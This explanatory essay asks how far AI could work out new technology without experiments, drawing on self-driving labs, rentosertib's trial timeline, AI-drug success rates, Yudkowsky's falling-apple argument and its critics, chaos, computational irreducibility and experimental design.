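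Heating was by far the longest step, averaging 21 hours per cycle. The laboratory's two furnaces each held six samples, so it could have heated at most about 730 in 53 days. Faster AI would not shorten the heating, though more furnaces would allow more samples.

Choosing experiments well can still save a lot of time. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies, in which learned models typically reached a given result with one sixth as many experiments as the comparison method. Someone who tries materials at random needs 69 attempts for an even chance of finding one in the best 1%. A sixfold saving would reduce this to about 12.

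The comparison was usually with random choice, but a good chemist does not choose at random. Many of the studies also used recorded results from past experiments instead of running new ones. In one of the few direct tests, 85 sets of conditions chosen by a learning algorithm produced four times as many good solar-cell films as conditions spread evenly over the possibilities. The review's largest saving for finding catalysts was twentyfold, again compared with random choice.

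Computation is no longer the main limit on producing candidate materials. Chemists often don't know which competing substances are missing from a database, whether the elements will mix, or which recipe will work. They learn this from experiments that take hours or weeks, and then have to identify what they made.

### Rentosertib, from target to patients

Medicines take longer to test because researchers have to wait for the effects on people. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. The target, TNIK, is a protein that helps activate the cells that produce scar tissue.

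*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, which describes the drug's discovery, reports that going from the search for a target to a candidate ready for safety studies took about 18 months. Insilico completed the first human trials 30 months after the start, according to AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*. By comparison, *AI in Drug Discovery* says that getting from a target to the first human trials often takes three to six years.

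| Stage | Time | People |
|---|---|---|
| From target search to drug candidate | 18 months | None |
| Phase I (safety) completed | 30 months after the start | 78 healthy volunteers in the main trial |
| Phase IIa (safety, dose and early signs of benefit) | 12 weeks of treatment | 71 patients |
| Phase III (whether it works in a larger group) | First patient dosed in September 2026 | Trial under way |
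| Approval, if all goes well | Late 2029 to late 2030 | |

The Phase IIa results were encouraging. The trial measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that after 12 weeks, this had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in those who took a placebo. But the 60-milligram group had only 18 patients and the placebo group 17. If one patient in the 60-milligram group had done 360 millilitres worse, that group's average would have been 20 millilitres lower. Twelve weeks is also a short time for a disease that progresses over years.

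Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of Phase III in July. In the company's September announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, the lead investigator estimates that approval could take another three to four years if things go well. That is at least twice as long as the AI-assisted search for the drug took.

Researchers can't yet replace this wait with a calculation. AlphaFold can predict the shape of a protein such as TNIK, which helps chemists design a molecule that fits it. But they can't tell from the shape whether blocking the protein will slow the disease without causing serious harm. Virtual cells don't yet reliably predict what happens when a gene is changed in a single cell, and lung disease involves many kinds of cell over several years.

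### Do AI-found drugs fail less often?

The evidence so far suggests that AI-found drugs do better than the historical average in Phase I trials but not in Phase II. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a 2024 analysis which found that 21 of 24 AI-found molecules (88%) had succeeded in Phase I by the end of 2023, compared with a historical rate of 40–65%. With only 24 molecules, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 97%. In Phase II the rate was about 40%, close to the historical average, and the sample was even smaller.

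A newer comparison found similar results. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that AI-assisted drugs at small companies had a Phase I success rate of 75% over the latest three years, substantially higher than the rate for other drugs at similar companies. Phase II success rates were about the same. Too few AI-assisted drugs had completed Phase III for a meaningful comparison.

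*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference between the phases to what each one tests. Phase I mainly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and removes it, and AI seems to help design molecules that do well on both. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which AI has not yet made noticeably easier to predict.

However, the Phase I advantage may not come from AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Andreas Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI-assisted projects have worked on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. A fair test would compare AI-assisted drugs with other drugs for equally familiar targets.

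If the advantage is real, it is useful even if Phase II success rates don't improve. At the historical rates, between 16% and 26% of drugs that enter Phase I pass both phases. With a Phase I rate of 75% and a Phase II rate of 40%, the share would be 30%. Companies would spend less on molecules that fail early, though most drugs would still fail.

Several prominent AI-assisted drugs have failed or been dropped. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists Recursion's REC-994, which showed limited benefit, and a cancer programme that Exscientia ended after a competitor's results suggested the approach would not work well. BenevolentAI cut its workforce by 30% after its lead drug failed.

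Drug development is limited mainly by unknown biology and by the time spent on trials and between them. Roland reports that the industry's average time to develop a drug rose in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade. The gaps between trials grew, and the trials took longer, partly because of the time needed to recruit patients.

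## Whether an AI could work out all technology in advance

If physicists already know the laws of everyday matter, an AI that reasoned well enough from those laws might be able to design new technology without a laboratory. In the strong form of this claim, an AI could derive every technological outcome from known laws by reasoning alone, and people would only have to build the drugs, materials and engines it designed. In the weak form, a capable AI could design some major technologies with few or no experiments.

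Evidence against the strong claim often doesn't count against the weak one. For example, no foreseeable computer could simulate a day of a human cell's activity atom by atom, but that is little evidence about whether an AI could design a better battery on its third attempt.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. His story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that people learn far less from their observations than they could. It takes place in a world where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to brighten or dim, one star each second, so each change carries one bit. The changes stop after 4,194,304 bits, about seven weeks later.

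Scientists in the story notice that the bits come in groups of 32 and nearly repeat after every 512 groups. Some conclude that the message is a picture of a five-dimensional world flattened onto a grid, while others think it encodes a cellular automaton. Ten years later a second picture arrives and rules out the leading automaton theories. By the fifth picture, the scientists know the physics of the other world well enough to predict almost exactly what they will see.

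In the story's best-known passage, Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still favour Newton's theory. He has in mind a reasoner that correctly updates the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in.

He accepts that data limit what anyone can learn. On average, each new bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so picking one hypothesis out of a million equally likely ones takes at least 20 bits. But three frames from a basic webcam contain about 22 million bits before compression, which could be enough to distinguish among far more hypotheses.

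However, hardly any of those bits help to choose between Newton and Einstein. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist, argues that the passage is wrong or at least misleading, and a short calculation supports the objection. At 30 frames per second, an apple falls about 2.2 centimetres between the first frame and the third. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by roughly seven parts in ten billion, which over that distance is about a tenth of an atom's width, while one pixel might cover a millimetre. General relativity could therefore be on the list only as one of many theories that fit the frames equally well.

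Yudkowsky's theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out in full, because that would require solving the halting problem. Even a crude version quickly becomes impossible, because the number of programs doubles with each added bit. The 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd allowed for the whole observable universe would be enough to run one step of every program up to about 400 bits long, the length of 50 typed characters. A real superintelligence would therefore need good shortcuts for finding theories. Scientists have some too, because mathematicians often develop the tools before scientists need them. Yudkowsky points out that Bernhard Riemann invented his curved geometries before Einstein had a use for them.

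In 2022 Yudkowsky described a scenario in which an AI designs molecular machines that build other machines. He offered it as a lower bound on what a sufficiently capable AI could do. The scenario is an ambitious version of the weak claim, because several new designs would have to work one after another with almost no testing. Nobody knows whether such machines are possible.

Yudkowsky does not hold the strong claim. He and Nate Soares address the question in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that even a civilisation of extremely fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results, but that this would slow it down much less than people expect.

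### Relativity from what physicists knew in 1911

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a test of how much an AI can discover from old data. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he suggested training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, meaning artificial general intelligence. In an earlier interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, he asked whether a system that plays Go at champion level could have invented the game.

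By 1911 Einstein had most of what he needed to work out how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Astronomers had found that Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory explains, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. But the figure he predicted that year was only half the correct one. He corrected it in 1915 by improving the theory, four years before astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse.

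The book's website uses this episode to argue that a good enough reasoner need not always wait for new data, because careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right from how it explained Mercury's orbit. This is a fair point about theories, but astronomers found the anomaly in that orbit through long observation, and nobody could have derived it by thought alone.

Researchers have begun to try versions of the test, and *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes several that mostly failed. Michael Hla trained a language model on text from before 1900 and then told it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, which helped lead him to general relativity. Most of the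 model's answers imitated the language of old books without connecting the phenomena.

Another group, including Nick Levine, trained a model on text from before 1930. It could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because old documents are often misdated and later material had slipped into the training text. Anyone who reports a success will have to rule out such leaks. Failures are not strong evidence either, because a model trained only on text that old has much less to learn from than a modern one.

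In a cleaner experiment, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues showed an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, to test whether it would find the law of gravity. According to 张, the model produced a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that such failures have a structural cause. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction is applying a rule to a case, as in proving a theorem. Induction is inferring a rule from many cases, and abduction is proposing a new explanation, often from very little data, as Einstein did. Zahavy thinks a language model could have derived the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but not come up with the assumptions.

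Even a clear success on the 1911 test would support only part of the claim about technology. General relativity is a law, and an AI with access to a library can look it up. Most engineering needs no new laws, but it is difficult to work out what the known laws imply for a particular piece of matter. The test does not measure the ability to do this.

### Four premises

A full argument for the strong claim needs four premises:

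1. Physicists know the relevant laws.
2. The laws determine the outcome.
3. A computer can carry out the calculation.
4. The AI knows the starting state.

The first premise is largely true for everyday matter, and the second is true for many purposes. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities, and chaos magnifies small differences, but a designer usually cares about averages over enormous numbers of atoms. The current through a copper wire, for example, does not depend on the path of any single electron.

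The third premise fails for exact simulation of anything as large as a cell, and often for approximate calculations too. The physicist who criticised the falling-apple passage has made this argument about band gaps, which standard methods still get wrong by several per cent even for simple crystals. The physicist also points out that no law of nature guarantees a fast and accurate approximation for every problem. An AI might find better approximations than people have, but nobody can know in advance how good they will be.

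The fourth premise is the weakest, because more intelligence does not supply missing facts. The same physicist gives the example of an AI that has to guess a password on its first attempt, with a note saying that the password is the name of the owner's first cat. The AI can guess that common names are more likely. But if the cat came from a stranger who had already named it, the AI would need to know about a person it has never encountered.

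Facts of this kind matter in engineering and medicine too. Predicting how well a block of silicon conducts electricity requires knowing what impurities it contains. Replacing one silicon atom in a million with boron increases the number of mobile charges about five-millionfold. The order of the three billion base pairs in the human genome is another example. It cannot be worked out from the Schrödinger equation alone, because it is a result of evolutionary history and the laws of physics would have allowed countless other sequences.

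The strong claim is therefore false if taken literally. A more interesting version would let the AI use everything people have already recorded, including the genome. That would be enough for some technologies but not for others. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data, and that people have drawn the wrong lesson from the success of chess computers. A chess program can generate unlimited practice games because the rules of chess are complete. We have no complete set of rules for the human body, so a program designing a drug could train on its own simulation for years and learn only the simulation's mistakes.

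### Science has to explain nature, but engineers can choose

Wolfram objects to the third premise. Asked whether AI can answer every open scientific question, he replies "firmly no", because of computational irreducibility. He compares this limit to Gödel's theorem, which ended the hope of settling all of mathematics by a mechanical procedure.

Wolfram also raises an objection to his own argument, which is that people might only ever want to know things that have shortcuts, and much of science and technology has grown up around such things. He answers that we often face questions in nature that don't have them. This is convincing for science, which has to deal with hurricanes and cancers as they are, but less so for technology, since an engineer who can't predict how a design will behave can pick a different one.

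A larger mind would have more designs to choose from. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram describes scientific and technological progress as finding more and more pockets of reducibility. Human languages have about 30,000 common words, and he suggests that a bigger brain might handle millions of concepts, each marking a regularity that people have not noticed. Such a brain still couldn't overcome irreducibility, but it could build things no person would think of.

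Wolfram repeatedly brought up computational irreducibility in a 2024 debate with Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI. It is a weaker objection to the idea that AI is dangerous than to the claim that an AI could work out all technology in advance, because an AI can outperform people without being able to predict everything.

Medicine lies somewhere between science and engineering. Chemists can choose the molecule, but they can't choose the body it has to work in.

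### Building from predictable parts

Computer chips show how much a designer can work out in advance by choosing parts that behave predictably. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible inputs, too many for anyone to test. But engineers can build it as a chain of 64 identical cells, each adding two binary digits and a carry. One cell has only eight possible inputs. If it handles all eight correctly, a short proof shows that the whole chain adds correctly.

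Engineers deal with the unknown starting state in a similar way. For example, they purify silicon and then add the atoms they want, rather than studying the impurities it already contains.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular machines, calls one use of this approach exploratory engineering. It means designing things that nobody can build yet, using only well-established science and wide safety margins. The aim is to show that a given kind of device is possible, so the design need not be the best one or the one people eventually build.

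Rockets are a good historical example. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation

Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

Here Δ*v* is the change in the rocket's speed, *u* is the speed of its exhaust, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are its masses before and after burning the fuel. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must start out 8.5 times as heavy as it ends up. Anyone in 1903 could have concluded from this that spaceflight was difficult but possible.

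In the early 1960s, engineers developing the F-1 engine for the Moon rocket knew the laws governing the burning gas, but could not calculate its behaviour accurately enough to design a stable engine. The burning fuel was prone to violent oscillations that could destroy the engine. The engineers ran about 2,000 full-scale tests to solve the problem, and set off small explosives inside running engines to check that the oscillations died away.

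*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* makes a similar point about molecular machines. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because the manufacturers have thoroughly studied every component. No one has yet catalogued the parts for molecular machines in this way, and doing so would take experiments.

### Hard problems with easy cases

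The critic of the falling-apple passage also argues that Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario almost certainly contains at least one step that nobody could compute in practice, and that one such step would defeat the plan. *10 quick takes about AGI* (2023) replies that proofs of worst-case difficulty are weak evidence of practical limits. A designer has to solve only one case, which may have regularities that make it easier, and can often change the plan to avoid the problem.

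The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of points, supports the reply. It is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no method to solve every large case quickly. One case, taken from the layout of a computer chip, has 85,900 points, and the number of possible routes through them has more than 386,000 digits. Yet in 2006 a group including David Applegate and William Cook found a route and proved that none was shorter.

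This reply rebuts a bad argument against the weak claim, but it doesn't show that any particular design is easy. A single case can also be hard. For example, the full version of the AES cipher has withstood decades of attacks, including recent ones by AI. Engineers may not know whether their case is easy or hard until they try.

### Pinball and balancing sticks

Heninger and Johnson argue that even a superintelligence could do little better than people at two kinds of task. Some, like noughts and crosses, are so easy that people already do them perfectly. Others are so hard, mainly because of chaos, that nobody can do them well, however clever they are.

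AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* gives the example of a player who knows where the ball started to within the width of an atom. Even this player could predict the ball's path to within a centimetre for fewer than 12 bounces. If each bounce magnified the error about fivefold, 12 bounces would magnify it about 240 million times, turning an atom's width into a couple of centimetres, and neither a better computer nor a more skilful launch would prevent this.

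But good pinball players still score higher than bad ones. They try to keep the ball where they can control it and away from the bumpers, where nobody can predict its path. A reply to *You can't predict a game of pinball* draws the general lesson that avoiding situations that demand genius is better than having the genius. Another reply, posted under Heninger and Johnson's essay, says that a sensible person would ask an AI for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

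Feedback is often more useful than prediction. When a metre-long stick stands on its end, any tilt grows about 46-fold every second. For the stick to stay nearly upright for ten seconds on its own, its top would have to start within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres of the balance point, which is hundreds of times smaller than the width of a proton. Yet many people can balance a stick on one hand for longer than that by watching the top and moving their hand.

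Instability can even help anyone who can measure and correct, because a small push has a large effect later. NASA used this in the 1980s to send an old spacecraft past a comet with very little fuel. Small manoeuvres set up a series of passes by the Moon, whose gravity provided most of the change in course.

Feedback works only if the controller can detect the error and correct it before it grows too large. An engineer can adjust a chemical plant every second, but a doctor who finds an unexpected side effect after five years is too late to change the first dose.

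Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the essay by Heninger and Johnson treats two separate questions as one. He agrees that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, but he expects it to be far more capable than people. He imagines an AI that can do the work of ten trillion unusually clever people, each thinking at 100 times normal speed. In one year it would do more than 100 times as much thinking as everyone who has ever lived, but it still couldn't predict the thirteenth bounce of a pinball.

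### How many experiments would remain

Past inventions usually took a lot of trial and error, and some critics of Yudkowsky expect the same for an AI. The Wright brothers went from their first kite in 1899 to powered flight in 1903. In 1901 they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wings, partly because the standard figure for calculating lift was about 50% too high.

This history is a weaker guide than it looks. Scientists had written down the equations of air flow by the 1840s, but nobody could solve them for a wing. Today an engineer can calculate the lift of a wing like the Wrights' on an ordinary computer. Someone with more computing power may therefore be able to skip experiments that people once needed, at least where the laws and materials are well understood.

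Where experiments are still necessary, they soon become the slowest step. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies illustrates this with a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which are spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes, so it is only two and a half times as fast. In drug development, finding the drug already takes less time than testing it. Even if an AI could find a drug like rentosertib in a day instead of 18 months, the final trial and approval would still take years.

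Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a clever reasoner can also shorten the time spent on testing. It can look for a faster test that is equally reliable, run many rough tests in parallel, or build equipment that carries out the tests more quickly. Sometimes it can skip the test and design something that works whichever theory is right. Their example is the GPS satellites, which were programmed with two clocks, one that allowed for Einstein's theory and one that did not.

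They also suggest testing many things at once and using more analysis to separate their effects. Statisticians have done this for a century. Suppose a chemist wants to know how each of seven ingredients affects a material. Changing one ingredient at a time takes eight experiments, including one with no changes, and each ingredient's effect is the difference between just two results. The chemist could instead change several ingredients in each experiment, following a suitable pattern, and use all eight results to estimate every effect. This halves the random error. Matching that accuracy one ingredient at a time would take four times as many experiments.

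But the saving depends on the assumption that the ingredients do not affect one another. If two of them work only in combination, the eight results can be misleading, and the chemist needs more experiments to find out. Better analysis helps experimenters learn more from each experiment mainly when they already know something about the system.

Parallel tests can't replace waiting either. Treating 26,000 patients for a week adds up to the same amount of treatment as treating 100 patients for five years, but it won't show whether the drug is safe after five years. To learn that from a short trial, a company would need an early sign that reliably predicts the later outcome, and finding one takes long trials too.

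Even a few experiments can make a large difference. If a design has 20 new stages, each with an 80% chance of working as planned, the chance that all 20 work the first time is about 1%. If the engineers can test each stage separately and redo the ones that fail, they will finish after an average of 25 attempts. An AI that raised the chance for each stage to 99% would succeed on its first try 82% of the time. Much of the disagreement about the weak claim is about how high the chance for each stage could be when nobody has ever made the parts, and neither side has data on this.

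Engineers adapt their methods to the consequences of failure. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts software, which programmers release and then repair, with space probes, which have to work the first time. The James Webb Space Telescope unfolded successfully in January 2022, although any one of 344 faults could have ended the mission. This success took physical testing as well as thought. Engineers rehearsed the unfolding on the ground, and a vibration test in 2018 shook fasteners loose from the sunshield cover.

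### What the results of 2025 and 2026 changed

The objection that recent results have weakened most is that AI can only recombine what people already know. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), during ten days in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and a candidate theory of quantum gravity. In May, an AI had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mullainathan, whose own experiment on gravity had gone badly, called the disproof a real conceptual advance. The AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions, though he thought it had mostly combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

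Zahavy wrote before these results appeared. They don't directly contradict his argument, since he had expected AI to become good at deduction. But they make it riskier to say that a language model is structurally incapable of a new idea. VentureBeat also reports that people still choose the problems, suggest the first strategies and interpret the output.

The theory of gravity will be much harder to test than the proof, because it has to agree with nature and the effects it predicts may be far too small for any instrument to detect. An AI could produce a hundred such theories without making it any clearer which one is right.

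The objection about approximations is weaker than it was in 2023. Chemists have since estimated the energy of the standard FeMo-co model on ordinary computers, and learned models can sample the shapes of many proteins without a long simulation. These methods still depend on data or insight into a particular molecule, so they support optimism about specific problems but not about every calculation.

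The objections about missing facts and slow tests have hardly changed, because researchers still have to make each new material and test each new drug on patients.

Nothing in these results affects the argument from chaos or Wolfram's argument from irreducibility.

### Predicting, listing and finding

"Working out all technology" can mean predicting which technologies people will have, listing every technology that is possible, or finding one that does a particular job. An argument that an AI could not do one of these may not apply to the others.

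The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic argument against prediction in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. A common illustration is that someone who predicts the invention of the wheel in detail must be able to describe a wheel, and has therefore already invented it.

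Popper also argued that no predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results before it reaches them. This resembles the later theorems by Gorard and Wolpert and has a similar limitation, in that it restricts forecasting but doesn't rule out inventing something early. A capable AI might well predict what slower human scientists will discover by discovering it first, though it couldn't know its own discoveries before making them.

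Forecasting technology also means forecasting what people will want. AT&T launched a video telephone service in Pittsburgh in 1970. The equipment worked, but few customers signed up. An engineer in 1960 could have used known physics to show that the device was possible, but not to predict how well it would sell. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict, even for a superintelligence. If they are right, this further limits how well anyone could predict which inventions will catch on.

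An AI could not list every possible technology because there are too many. A small protein of 100 amino acids can have any of 20¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. That is ten billion times Lloyd's limit on the number of operations for the whole observable universe. An AI could describe large families of proteins with a general rule, but it could not examine the members one by one.

It is possible to list every design when the designs are small enough. A Turing machine with two internal states and three symbols is specified by six instructions, each with 12 options, so there are just under three million such machines. Wolfram found one of them by systematic search in the 1990s, and a proof in 2007 showed it was universal. The simplest universal machine known before then had seven states and four symbols. Wolfram says he would never have found the smaller one by thinking about it.

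Finding one design that works can be much easier than the number of possible designs suggests, because many of them may work. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about six trillion proteins, each with a stretch of 80 random amino acids, and looked for any that would bind to ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. They found four unrelated families that did, even though they had sampled only about one in 10⁹¹ of the possible sequences.

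The experiment took place in test tubes, where all the proteins folded at once. At the rate quoted earlier for a million atoms, ten days per millisecond, Anton 3 would take about 160 billion years to simulate a millisecond of each one. An AI that understood binding well could ignore nearly all the candidates, and smaller simulations run faster. But when an experiment can test trillions of designs in a few drops of liquid, even a very capable AI might find it quicker to run the experiment than to simulate it.
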